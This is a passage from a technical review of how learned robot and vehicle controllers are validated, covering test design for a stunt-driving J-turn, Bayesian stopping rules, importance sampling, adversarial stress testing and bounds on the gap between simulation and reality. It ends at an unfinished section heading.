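The pass criterion should describe a safe outcome directly. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) counts a simulated landing as safe only if the vehicle's position, vertical speed, horizontal speed and tilt are all within limits at touchdown and both landing legs are in contact with the ground. Some of the paper's simulated landings failed this test despite earning a high reward. A smooth approach can earn enough reward to offset a hard touchdown.

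The test conditions and the criterion also need to be independent of training. If a test repeats the training conditions and scores the controller by its training reward, it mostly measures whether training succeeded. It will not include any disturbance that training left out, or detect any kind of failure that the reward did not penalise.

### A stunt-driving controller outside its training conditions

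*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests how much this independence matters. The controller, G-Maneuver, performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Such a turn could in principle avoid a collision that braking cannot.

G-Maneuver divides the turn into five phases, each with a fixed command, and learns both the commands and the points at which the car switches between them. The two most important points are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the change in heading at which it starts to counter-steer. The training objective penalised errors in the final heading, collisions and jerky motion. Development used only dry asphalt and one starting state, and the reported success rate was 90.11%.

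To choose the test conditions, Chandra Shekar and colleagues used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that attributes accidents to unsafe control decisions as well as broken parts. For each physical limit, they asked how the car could violate it, which measurement would reveal the violation, which control decision would cause it, and which condition would make that decision more likely. They then used that condition as a test parameter.

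| Failure | Control decision behind it | Parameters to vary |
|---|---|---|
| The car turns too little or too far | Switching phase too early or too late | Switching points, starting state |
| The tyres reach the limit of their grip | Steering harder than friction allows | Weather and road friction |
| The spin becomes uncontrollable | Letting the rotation grow too fast | Reverse speed, steering |
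| The car rolls too far | Shifting too much weight to one side | Reverse speed, road friction |

The trials covered every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds and three heading changes. The waiting time determined how far the simulated car had settled on its suspension. The trials also varied two things that should make no difference: whether it was day or night, and how long the simulation continued after the turn, with three lengths tested. This gave 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials.

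A trial passed if the car turned 180 ± 10 degrees and had settled by the end. "Settled" meant that for the last half second it rotated at no more than 20 degrees per second and slid at an angle of no more than 15 degrees. The training objective contained no such requirement.

The car completed the turn in only 215 trials (18.7%), and in 20 of those it had not settled, which left 195 passes (16.9%). It turned too little in 666 trials and too far in 271.

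Among the physical conditions, the starting state affected the pass rate most. The pass rate was zero for the 288 trials that began after a half-second wait, probably because the car was still settling, and 17.0% to 27.1% for longer waits. The pass rate in fog was only 4.9%, but the cars in those trials were already rolling slowly at the start, so either the fog or the rolling could be the cause. The pass rate in rain, which had the least friction, was 22.6%, slightly above the 20.1% in clear weather. Pass rates barely changed with the two parameters that should have had no effect.

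The switching points mattered at least as much. The controller never passed with six of the twelve combinations of reverse speed and heading change. At 10 metres per second, it passed in 37.5% to 56.2% of trials, depending on the heading change. At 6 metres per second, it passed only with the earliest switch to counter-steering, and at 14 or more it almost never passed. Because a later switch helped at 10 metres per second but prevented success at 6, varying one setting at a time would have been misleading.

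The figure of 16.9% is a share of grid points, so it does not estimate how often the car would fail on a road. Because two parameters had no effect, the 1,152 trials cover only 192 distinct conditions, each run six times. More importantly, Chandra Shekar and colleagues say the test conditions caused most of the fall from 90.11%, but those conditions include changes to the switching points, which are settings of the controller itself.

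The best combination of settings passed 54 of its 96 trials. All of these passes came from the 72 trials with longer waits, a pass rate of 75% for that group. This rate probably overstates reliability, because the combination was picked as the best of twelve after the trials were run. Unfamiliar weather and starting states reduced reliability, but by much less than the headline result suggests. G-Maneuver also corrects itself only when it switches phase, so a controller that reacts many times a second might cope better.

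The evidence on pass criteria is stronger. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and counted movement after the controller had finished. By that score, the best combination was a reverse speed of 18 metres per second with the latest switch, which had a 54.2% success rate. Under the stricter test, that combination never succeeded, because the car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and then coasted the rest of the way round.

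Chandra Shekar and colleagues also ran two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper, at a low reverse speed where the simulator predicted the turn could succeed. The car turned through 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, so both runs met the heading criterion. Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence, since the 95% lower bound on the success rate is only 22%. The runs also showed that the simulator had produced several times the real sideways acceleration but only about a tenth of the real body roll. The simulated sideways load peaked at about 4.9 times gravity, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. These errors are a reason to put little trust in the finding that rain did little harm.

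### Feeding failures back into training

The *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* makes such tests part of development. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), a slide presentation, sets out seven steps:

1. State the requirements.
2. Build the simulator and choose a learning algorithm.
3. Define the reward and the safety requirements.
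4. Train the controller.
5. Test it under disturbances.
6. Compare the candidates and qualify one for use.
7. Integrate it into the system, where use will produce new requirements.

For the fifth step, *RL-STPA* divides a flight into phases and tests each separately. In one phase, the drone had to pass a tree:

| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
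| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, a cluster of three trees reduced the success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the controller is safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second if obstacles do not vary in size.

That conclusion is too strong for such a small test. The still-air result comes from 20 flights. If the 95% success rate also comes from 20 flights, one flight failed, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to about 25%. The success criterion was also too lenient. The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, but some still-air flights counted as successes even though the drone came closer.

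Senczyszyn and colleagues then added wind to the training, and according to the slides, success rose to 95% in the case where it had been 55%. This is an improvement, but the wind test is no longer independent of training. If developers keep retraining a controller until it passes the same test, its final score will tend to overstate how well it handles other conditions. They can reduce this problem by reserving some disturbances and obstacle layouts for a final test.

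### Deciding when to stop

A test campaign also needs a rule for deciding when there is enough evidence. With a fixed number of trials, developers waste runs on obviously bad controllers and may stop too early on ones that are nearly good enough. After every simulated landing, Jiang and Yang instead update the probability that the controller meets its target, then approve it, reject it or continue testing.

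Their target is a true success rate, p, of at least 95%. Before the first trial, they treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, Bayes' rule gives p a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the approval probability is the part of that distribution above the target:

q = P(p ≥ 0.95 | S successes, F failures)

They approve the controller if q reaches 0.95 and reject it if q falls to 0.05. They make no decision before trial 30 and stop after trial 100 even if the result is still unclear.

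Jiang and Yang applied the rule to 12 versions of a controller for a simplified two-dimensional landing task, saved at different stages of training with two learning algorithms. The rule rejected nine of them after 30 to 32 trials and approved one. Two were undecided after 100 trials, including one with a success rate of 95.7%. That version would have passed a simple comparison with the 95% target, but its approval probability was only 0.57.

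Jiang and Yang report that they approved the successful controller at trial 74, a number that does not fit the rule. Without any failures, q is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ after n trials and first reaches 0.95 at trial 58. With one failure before then, q first reaches 0.95 at trial 92. The controller's final approval probability of 0.9645 does match 99 successes in 100 trials, so the approval itself is consistent with the rule.

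Checking after every trial also gives a poor controller more than one chance to pass. A controller with a true success rate just below 95% has a 5% chance of 58 successes in a row, and a nearly 3% chance of failing once early on and then not again before trial 92, so it would be approved in about 8% of campaigns. Jiang and Yang leave a full study of such errors to future work.

A target of 95% still allows one failed landing in 20, far too many for a delivery drone. With a target of 99.9%, the same rule would require about 3,000 landings without a failure, roughly in line with the rule of three.

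### The cost of rare failures

The drone's developers estimated their failure rate by plain Monte Carlo sampling, which draws each set of disturbances from the distribution expected in service. If the true rate in the simulator is p, the relative standard error after n runs (the standard error as a fraction of p) is

√[(1 − p)/(np)] ≈ 1/√(np)

The precision therefore depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures. The drone failed five times in 10,000 landings, so its estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of about 45%. Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 failures. If the controller fails once in a million landings, observing that many would take about 100 million runs. At one second each, the runs would take about three years on one processor or 28 hours on a thousand, and the developers would have to repeat them after every change to the controller.

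Importance sampling reduces this cost by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability of a set of disturbances x in service, and q(x) its probability in the test. If I(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

The ratio P/q is the weight given to each failure. If the test makes a condition a thousand times as common as it is in service, each failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the test gives some probability to every condition that could occur in service and cause a failure.

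Suppose the drone fails only when a violent gust arrives just before touchdown. Such a gust occurs in one landing in 100,000, and the drone then fails one time in ten, so the overall failure rate is one in a million. The developers could include such a gust in half of their simulated landings. Each failure would get a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. About 5% of the simulated landings would fail, and 1,900 runs would give 10% precision, which would take 100 million runs with plain sampling.

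However, this saving depends on knowing what is dangerous. Suppose a second fault, unrelated to gusts, also causes one failure in a million landings, so the true rate is twice as high. Only about 950 of the test landings would have no violent gust, and the chance of seeing the second fault in them is about 0.1%. Almost every campaign would therefore give an estimate of half the true rate, with a misleadingly small standard error. If the fault did appear in one of these landings, that single failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate roughly a thousandfold. The estimates would still be correct on average over many campaigns, but a developer runs only one.

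### Simulated traffic that provokes crashes

In road traffic, the dangerous conditions are sequences of actions by several drivers, which are much harder to list than gusts. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose these actions. Most of the time, the surrounding cars behave like recorded human drivers. At selected moments, the network makes one car more likely to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The probability of each move is known in both normal and test traffic, so multiplying the ratios of normal to test probability over a drive gives the weight of any crash when estimating the crash rate in normal traffic.

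Crashes are so rare that a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned nothing useful from them. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no crash was close and joined the rest together. This is the "dense" part of the method. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, plain sampling took 190 million tests to produce an estimate accurate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Testing with the trained traffic took about 91,000 on average, around 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also ran a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for plain sampling.

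The method was much faster than plain simulation, but at best it gives the same crash rate, so any difference between simulated and real drivers still affects the estimate. The learned test traffic can also introduce errors. A variant trained on data from its own current policy underestimated the crash rate. The study varied traffic and road layout but not other conditions, such as weather.

Later work has taken up the idea. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites the method as evidence that learning can actively expose failures. Chandra Shekar and colleagues accept that the method saves a great deal of testing, but object that it and similar work vary only the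 traffic. They designed the J-turn study to vary physical conditions such as friction instead.

### Searching for failures

Developers who want to repair a controller may care more about examples of failure than about the exact failure rate. Adversarial search looks for such examples directly by choosing disturbances that make the controller fail. But if the disturbances are unrestricted, the search will find absurd failures, such as a collision that no controller could avoid because an oncoming car swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment.

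Adaptive stress testing (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The search algorithm picks a disturbance at each time step, such as a gust or a sensor error. If the disturbances are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The algorithm needs no access to the controller's internal workings, and one version controls only the simulator's random number generator.

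Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. They searched for near-collisions in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft and reported the ones they found to the development team. They also looked for encounters that ACAS X handled badly but its predecessor, TCAS, handled well. Drone developers could use the same approach to find situations that a new version of their controller handles worse than the old one.

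*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures with less effort than the original tree search did. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) presents adaptive stress testing as a practical way to find failures without simplifying the scenario.

However, the number of failures that a search finds does not measure how often they occur. The search is designed to reach dangerous conditions, so a better search finds more failures in the same controller. In the traffic study, crashes occurred in 0.321% of the tests with provocative traffic but in only about 0.000016% of those with normal traffic, a roughly 20,000-fold difference. Feng and colleagues could correct for this by weighting the results, because they knew the probability of every move in both kinds of traffic. An ordinary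 search adjusts its choices as it learns and usually has no such weights.

The probability of the most likely failure does not solve the problem either, because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure. Suppose controller A fails in one sequence of gusts, which has a probability of one in a billion, and controller B fails in 10,000 sequences, each with a probability of one in ten billion. A search for the most likely failure would make A look ten times worse, although B fails a thousand times as often.

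A search that finds no failures is also inconclusive, since it may not have tested the conditions that cause them. Chandra Shekar and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran an adaptive search for the edges of the safe region on their existing J-turn results. The search used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 passes. It tested every level of every parameter but missed two small groups of passes at high reverse speeds. A search could miss a small group of failures in the same way.

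### Disturbances nobody listed

A simulation campaign can omit even obvious disturbances. Researchers at the University of Bristol trained a controller in simulation to fly a perched landing, an agile manoeuvre. In flight tests, the controller coped poorly with wind, which the simulation had left out. In *Reinforcement learning for a perched landing in the presence of wind*, Fletcher, Clarke and colleagues then added steady wind and turbulence to the simulated training.

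Hazard analysis makes such omissions less likely because it starts from what could go wrong with the machine and works back to the causes. But it can find only what its model of the machine can represent. Chandra Shekar and colleagues state that theirs left out actuator faults, sensing errors and other road users. Senczyszyn and colleagues also acknowledge that disturbance tests may miss rare cases.

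Developers can go further by testing effects instead of causes. A sudden sideways push on the drone could represent a gust, a collision with a bird or a swinging parcel, so a controller that tolerates every push up to a certain force has some protection against causes that nobody listed. This works less well when one cause has several effects at once. Ice on the rotors, for example, reduces thrust, adds weight and causes vibration.

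A rare condition that the simulated tests left out can cause most of the real failures. Suppose the drone fails once in a million simulated landings, but one real landing in 10,000 involves a condition that was never simulated. If the drone fails half the time in that condition, its real failure rate is about 50 in a million.

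## Mathematical bounds on the gap between simulation and reality

A mathematical bound can in principle cover conditions that nobody simulated. It converts a limit on the simulator's error in a single step into a limit on its error over a whole run. For the delivery drone, more simulated landings cannot reduce |s − r|, the gap between the simulated and real failure rates, but a bound would limit how large that gap could be.

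### The simulation lemma

The standard bound in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma, from around 1999. Suppose a policy runs for H steps and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so that its value, the expected total reward, lies between 0 and H. If every simulated step is within ε of the real one, the policy's values in simulation and in reality differ by at most about H²ε. One factor of H arises because the simulator can be wrong at any of the H steps, and the other because an error at one step can change the rewards at all later steps.

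With ε = 0.001, the bound for 100 steps is 10 out of a possible 100, which is informative. For 1,000 steps it is 1,000 out of a possible 1,000, so the real value could be anywhere in the possible range. A drone that receives 100 commands a second completes 1,000 steps in ten seconds, barely enough time for one landing.

The definition of ε makes the lemma more demanding than it looks. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) define ε as a limit on the total variation distance between the simulated and real next states, which must hold for every state, command and step. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality assign to any set of next states. It can be large even when the error in position is small. If the simulator always puts the drone at a height of 1.000 metres and the real drone is always at 1.001,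 the distance is 1, the maximum, because the two never agree. Random variation reduces the distance by making the outcomes overlap, but if both heights vary with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, an ε of 0.001 still requires their averages to agree to within 0.025 millimetres.

Wagenmaker and colleagues use the lemma to compare the policy that scores best in the simulator with the policy that is best in reality. The simulator may overestimate the first by up to H²ε and underestimate the second by as much, so the policy chosen in simulation can perform up to 2H²ε worse in reality than the best one.

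A more careful proof only halves the bound, to about 5 out of 100 and 500 out of 1,000, because an error at a late step can affect only the few rewards that remain. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) points out that the bound is also exaggerated because the usual proof lets the simulator misplace a further share ε of the probability at every step, which over a long run can add up to more than all of it. Counting each run as wrong only once, from its first error onwards, reduces the bound for 1,000 steps to about 368. That is still too loose to support a safety case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from how developers train simulators, because tighter analysis can improve the bound little further.

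Safety engineers usually care more about failure rates than rewards. If a run scores 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, each step can add at most ε to the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, so over H steps they differ by at most Hε. To keep this bound below the drone's simulated failure rate of 0.05% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be below one in two million, which no flight test could confirm.

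A policy can still succeed when the bound is large. The lemma assumes the most harmful error at every step and ignores the controller's ability to correct errors, so many policies transfer far better than it guarantees. But transfer can also fail completely. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck, and it failed in all six trials on a real robot arm. When they instead used the simulator to train policies that explored the task, and learned the task itself from the real data those policies collected, the robot succeeded in all six trials.

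### A gap measured by sampling

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measure ordinary distances on the hardware, because nobody can measure a total variation distance for every state of a drone. They put the robot in a random state, give the robot and the model the same random command, and record how far apart the two are one time step later. After N comparisons, they keep the largest discrepancy, Λ (lambda).

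Suppose the developers can accept a share p of discrepancies being larger than Λ, and take the level that a new discrepancy exceeds with probability p. Λ is below that level only if all N sampled discrepancies are, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N. So, with confidence 1 − (1 − p)^N, Λ is at least as large as a new discrepancy with probability at least 1 − p.

For p = 0.01 and 99% confidence, (0.99)^N must be no more than 0.01, so N must be at least 459. The 99% probability (1 − p) applies to the next comparison, while the 99% confidence allows for an unlucky set of samples. The rule of three uses the same calculation, with "failed landing" in place of "larger than Λ". The calculation works for any shape of distribution, and developers can use it without knowing why the simulator is wrong.

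Akella and colleagues applied this to a four-legged robot and to the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They modelled both as a unicycle, which has only a position and a heading. For the wheeled robots, 600 comparisons gave a Λ of 0.198, which should cover 99.5% of discrepancies at 95% confidence. A larger set of 2,400 was consistent with this. For the four-legged robot they made 100 comparisons, enough to cover 97% of discrepancies at the same confidence.

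The bound for the wheeled robots, Λ, was valid but loose. It appears to combine position in metres and heading in radians. In one step of 0.033 seconds, a robot can drive at most 0.7 centimetres and turn about 0.1 radians, so Λ was nearly twice the largest movement the model had to predict.

### Testing a controller in the widened simulator

Akella and colleagues then add the measured gap to the simulator. At every time step, they move the simulated robot by a random displacement, drawn uniformly from all those no larger than Λ. They run the controller through random scenarios in this modified simulator and give each run a safety score, which is negative if the robot crashes. By the same sampling argument, if the lowest score in 300 scenarios is not negative, the controller is safe in at least 99% of such scenarios, at 95% confidence. The method doesn't depend on how the controller works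 internally, so it would also work for a neural network.

The robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The wheeled robot also had to avoid three others that moved on their own. For each robot, the team tried at least ten sets of controllers before it found one that passed. Trying many candidates raises the chance that a poor one passes by luck, but the team also ran the final controllers through 20,000 simulated scenarios, and the results agreed with the bound. The controllers then worked on the hardware without further tuning, in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. By themselves, these hardware runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, respectively.

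One theorem covers single steps of the real robot, and the other covers whole runs in the widened simulator. Akella and colleagues say only that a controller that does well in that simulator "should likely" do well on the robot. The theorems therefore do not establish the abstract's claim of "an arbitrarily high probability" of safe behaviour on hardware.

One limitation is that the guarantee covers a single step, while a run lasts up to 200. If each step has a 99.5% chance of staying within Λ and the steps are independent, the chance that all 200 do is only 37%. If the steps are not independent, the theorem alone guarantees nothing about the whole run. To guarantee that every step stays within Λ in 99% of runs, the team would have needed a p of 0.00005 and about 60,000 comparisons instead of 600.

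The way the simulator adds the errors also matters. Suppose a drone's predicted position can be wrong by up to 1 millimetre per step in either direction. If each error is random and independent, most of them cancel, and after 100 steps the total has a standard deviation of about 6 millimetres. A steady draught that the model leaves out could push the drone 1 millimetre the same way at every step, for a total of 100 millimetres. Each of those errors is within the measured gap, but the widened simulator would almost never produce 100 in the same direction. To cover such cases, developers could add errors that persist, or search for the most harmful sequence of errors within the gap.

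### Gaps that vary with state and command

A single bound on the gap has to be large enough for the worst state, and it then applies to every state. A drone hovering at 20 metres gets the same allowance for error as one in the disturbed air just above the pad. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) replaces the single bound with a simulation-gap function, which sets a separate limit for each state x and command u.

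They cover the range of states with sample points so that every possible state lies within a distance d of one of them. From each point they try every permitted command in both a simple model, f, and a more detailed one, f̂, and record how far apart the next states are. They then fit the smallest function g of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that is at least as large as every recorded difference. A further term covers the states between the sample points:

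|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ g(x, u) + L·d

Here L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the difference and the fitted function can change as the state changes. Closer sample points give a smaller bound. For a pendulum, reducing d from 0.011 to 0.0022 cut the largest gap in angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056.

The controller then has to keep the system safe for every error within the function's limits. When the team designed a pendulum controller from the simple equations alone, the pendulum left the safe range in the detailed simulator. A controller that allowed for the gap between the equations and the simulator kept the pendulum within that range, but from fewer starting states.

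Sangeerth and colleagues describe these as "100% correctness guarantees", but they estimate L from finite data. If a wheel catches on a ledge between two sample points, the difference between the models jumps and the estimated L is too small. Sampling also becomes impractical for complex machines. The usual description of a drone has twelve state variables, so sampling ten values of each would require a trillion starting states.

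The next two studies change how the function is built. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network for g, because a polynomial of the wrong form can make the bound much too large. The network is more flexible, but the team allowed it to change steeply, which increases the term for the states between samples. In their example of a wheeled robot that can move sideways, this term is about 0.2 by the formula, while the network's largest values at the sample points were 0.11 and 0.08.

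In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) account for randomness, which the earlier functions ignored. They ran a controller based on the 2024 method 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random variation, and it hit an obstacle 44 times. To build the new function, they repeated each combination of state and command 1,000 times and bounded the gap between the average next state and the model's prediction. A controller based on this function had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

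However, the new guarantee covers only the average path, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half of a drone's landings are 1.2 metres to the left of the pad's centre and half are 1.2 metres to the right, the average landing is at the centre even though every landing misses. The guarantee's stated level of 95.95% is also doubtful, because the article's own formula gives only about 57% with the variance limits it prints.

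The gap in the 2026 example is also too large for any controller to guarantee safety. The robot's position may be wrong by about 0.112 at each step, but the robot can move only 0.01 per step in the same units, so the error could push it into an obstacle whatever it did. The article doesn't explain in detail how the team built its controller, so it is unclear how the successful runs relate to the guarantee.

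In all three studies, the "real" system is itself a simulator. The simple model consists of a few textbook equations, and the detailed one runs in Gazebo or PyBullet, two widely used robot simulators. The functions therefore bound the gap between two models. The gap between the detailed model and a physical robot remains unknown, and Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. They say their method supports real use if the detailed simulator is close to reality, which validation would have to establish.

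### A certified controller in a fan's wind

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) includes hardware. The study compared a controller backed by a mathematical proof with neural networks backed by random tests in simulation, using a four-rotor drone and a cart that balances a pole.

The proof uses the same kind of linear model as a stability margin, with matrices A and B, and a linear controller. The team computes the controller together with a matrix P for which sᵀPs, a kind of energy of the state s, shrinks at every step. The states with sᵀPs ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and a system that follows the linear model and starts inside the ellipsoid can never leave it. The real next state also includes a remainder for what the linear model leaves out, such as nonlinear motion, errors in A and B, and wind,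 but the proof sets that remainder to zero.

The neural networks start from the same ellipsoid. The team trains a network by making random changes to its weights and shifting the weights towards the changes that score best. It then tests the network on new random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set and trains again. A network passes when the tests show with 99% confidence that it breaks a safety limit or falls short of a minimum score in no more than 1% of scenarios. By the calculation above, 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough. Each time a network passes, the team enlarges the ellipsoid and repeats the process.

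The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the certified region for the cart and 224 times for the drone. The drone's ratio is larger because the drone has twelve state variables and the cart has four. In both cases the region grew by an average of about 57% along each axis.

Four policies trained by more common reinforcement learning methods all failed the same test. In the original region, they broke safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of scenarios for the cart and 5.3% to 47.6% for the drone, even though their training had converged to similarly good average rewards.

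Curcio and colleagues then ran the certified controller and two verified networks on the hardware, in still air and in front of a powerful fan. They had trained one of the networks with random noise in its measurements and commands. Each run lasted 1,000 control steps, at 50 steps a second. The table gives the number of steps the cart took to settle.

| Starting distance | Wind | Certified controller | Network | Network trained with noise |
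|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | None | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.10 m | Fan | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | None | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | Fan | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | None | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.28 m | Fan | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

The network trained with noise was clearly the best. The other network did not consistently beat the certified controller, which settled much sooner in the last test and ended closer to its target. The fan did not make the certified controller fail on the cart, where the controller's average position error never exceeded 4.5 centimetres.

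The three controllers performed about equally well in Gazebo, which the drone's manufacturer had configured to resemble the real machine. On the real drone, the certified controller was slower than the networks in still air and failed with the fan on. Curcio and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in the controller's linear model, which the wind made worse. The proof was still correct for that model, but the real drone did not behave like it. The difference did not appear in Gazebo, so a gap function that treated Gazebo as reality would have missed it too.

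The certified controller's safety proof assumed no disturbance, so this result does not show that random tests are better evidence than proofs. Robust control methods can prove safety for every disturbance up to a stated size, but they make the controller more cautious.

The statistical certificates did not cover the fan either. A network from the first stage of training passed the 1% test in the original ellipsoid but failed to balance the pole on the real cart. First-stage networks for the drone passed the test in one simulator, PyBullet, but crashed or failed to finish their course in another, Gazebo.

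Curcio and colleagues suggest that the size of the verified region can indicate whether a policy is ready for hardware, since the final networks succeeded where the first-stage ones failed. This is plausible because a policy that can recover from more states can tolerate more simulator error. But the final networks had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so the study cannot separate the effect of the region's size from that of the extra training.

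### What the samples have to represent

The sampling formula requires independent samples. Akella and colleagues tried to achieve this by sending the robot to a new random position before each comparison, and by letting it follow a random command for a while afterwards to reduce the influence of its earlier position. This makes successive positions nearly independent, but the samples still share other conditions, such as the robot, battery and floor.

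For an outdoor drone, the most important shared condition is the weather. Suppose the developers make 459 comparisons over ten days, and the size of the error depends mainly on the day. They then have about ten independent samples instead of 459, so at 99% confidence, the largest error they saw would cover only about 63% of days, not 99%.

The formula also assumes that the samples and the later flights come from the same distribution. Rotors wear, batteries age and winter air is denser than summer air, so a gap measured on new drones in June may be too small by January. The developers can check for this in service by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. If clearly more than 1% of the discrepancies exceed Λ, the old bound no longer holds. This check detects a change only after the drone has flown under the new conditions.

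The hardest condition to meet is that the sampled states match those the policy will visit. Akella and colleagues chose positions and commands uniformly at random, but a controller issues commands to complete a task and returns to some states repeatedly. If the drone's developers sample heights evenly between 0 and 50 metres, only 1% of their samples will come from the lowest half metre, where air pushed down by the rotors rebounds from the ground. A bound that covers 99% of the samples could be wrong throughout that half metre, which the drone passes through on every landing.

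*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that takes this into account. It averages the error over the states and commands that the policy produces in the simulator, so errors in states the policy never reaches do not count. To use this version, the developers would have to put the real drone into the states that occur in simulated landings, for example tilted by 20 degrees and falling at 1 metre per second just above the pad. They would also have to repeat the measurements after retraining, because a new policy visits different states.

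Comparing whole landings instead of single steps would avoid much of this difficulty. Each landing gives one discrepancy, such as the distance between the simulated and real touchdown points, which reflects both the states the policy reaches and how errors build up. The formula stays the same, but 459 comparisons now require 459 real landings, in weather representative of service conditions.

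## Trials run both in simulation and on real robots

Few developers could run 459 real landings to bound how wrong their simulator can be, but estimating how wrong it is on average takes far fewer. The drone's developers can fly a few dozen landings, simulate each one in the same conditions, and use the average difference to correct the result of a much larger set of simulated landings. This method works without a worst-case bound on the gap, but it requires paired trials, which developers of AI agents mostly lack.

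### Correcting a simulated average

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Suppose a trial scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The developers run N simulated trials and n paired trials, where Y is the real outcome of a pair and f is the simulated one. Their estimate of the real success rate is

(average of f over the N simulated trials) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs)

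The second term, called the rectifier, removes the simulator's bias. The estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the simulator is, provided the developers draw the paired conditions at random from the same distribution as the other simulated trials.

Consider an early version of the drone that still fails often in strong wind. The developers make 50 paired landings:

| | Real landing succeeds | Real landing fails |
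|---|---|---|
| Simulated landing succeeds | 33 | 8 |
| Simulated landing fails | 2 | 7 |

In the 50 paired conditions, the simulated drone lands successfully 41 times (82%) and the real one 35 times (70%), so the correction is −12 percentage points. In 2,000 further simulated attempts the drone succeeds 80% of the time, which gives a corrected estimate of 68%. This is slightly below the real drone's 70% because the simulated drone did better in the paired conditions than in the other 2,000, which suggests that the paired conditions were slightly easier than usual.

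The standard error of the estimate is

√(v_d/n + v_f/N)

where v_d is the variance of the differences Y − f and v_f is the variance of the simulated outcomes. Here v_d is 0.186 and v_f is 0.16, so the standard error is 0.062. The 50 real landings alone would give √(0.21/50), or 0.065. The 2,000 simulated landings have therefore added about as much information as five more real ones. Even a million would only reduce the standard error to 0.061, because the first term depends entirely on the pairs.

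The gain is small because the simulated and real outcomes disagree in 10 of the 50 pairs. With the same overall success rates, the number of disagreements could have been lower or higher:

| Pairs that disagree | Standard error of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 0.062 |
| 18 | 0.084 |

With 6 disagreements, the 50 pairs would be as informative as about 96 real landings. With 18, roughly the number expected by chance, the developers would do better to ignore the simulator. Simulation helps only if the differences between simulated and real outcomes vary less than the real outcomes do. This depends on whether the two agree on individual trials, so similar overall success rates are not enough.

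To get that agreement, the developers have to recreate each real landing closely. They can't control the wind, so they would have to record it during the flight and replay it in the simulator. If they recorded only the average wind speed, the simulated gusts would come at different times from the real ones, and the results in many pairs would differ even if the simulated physics were perfect.

### SureSim on a robot arm

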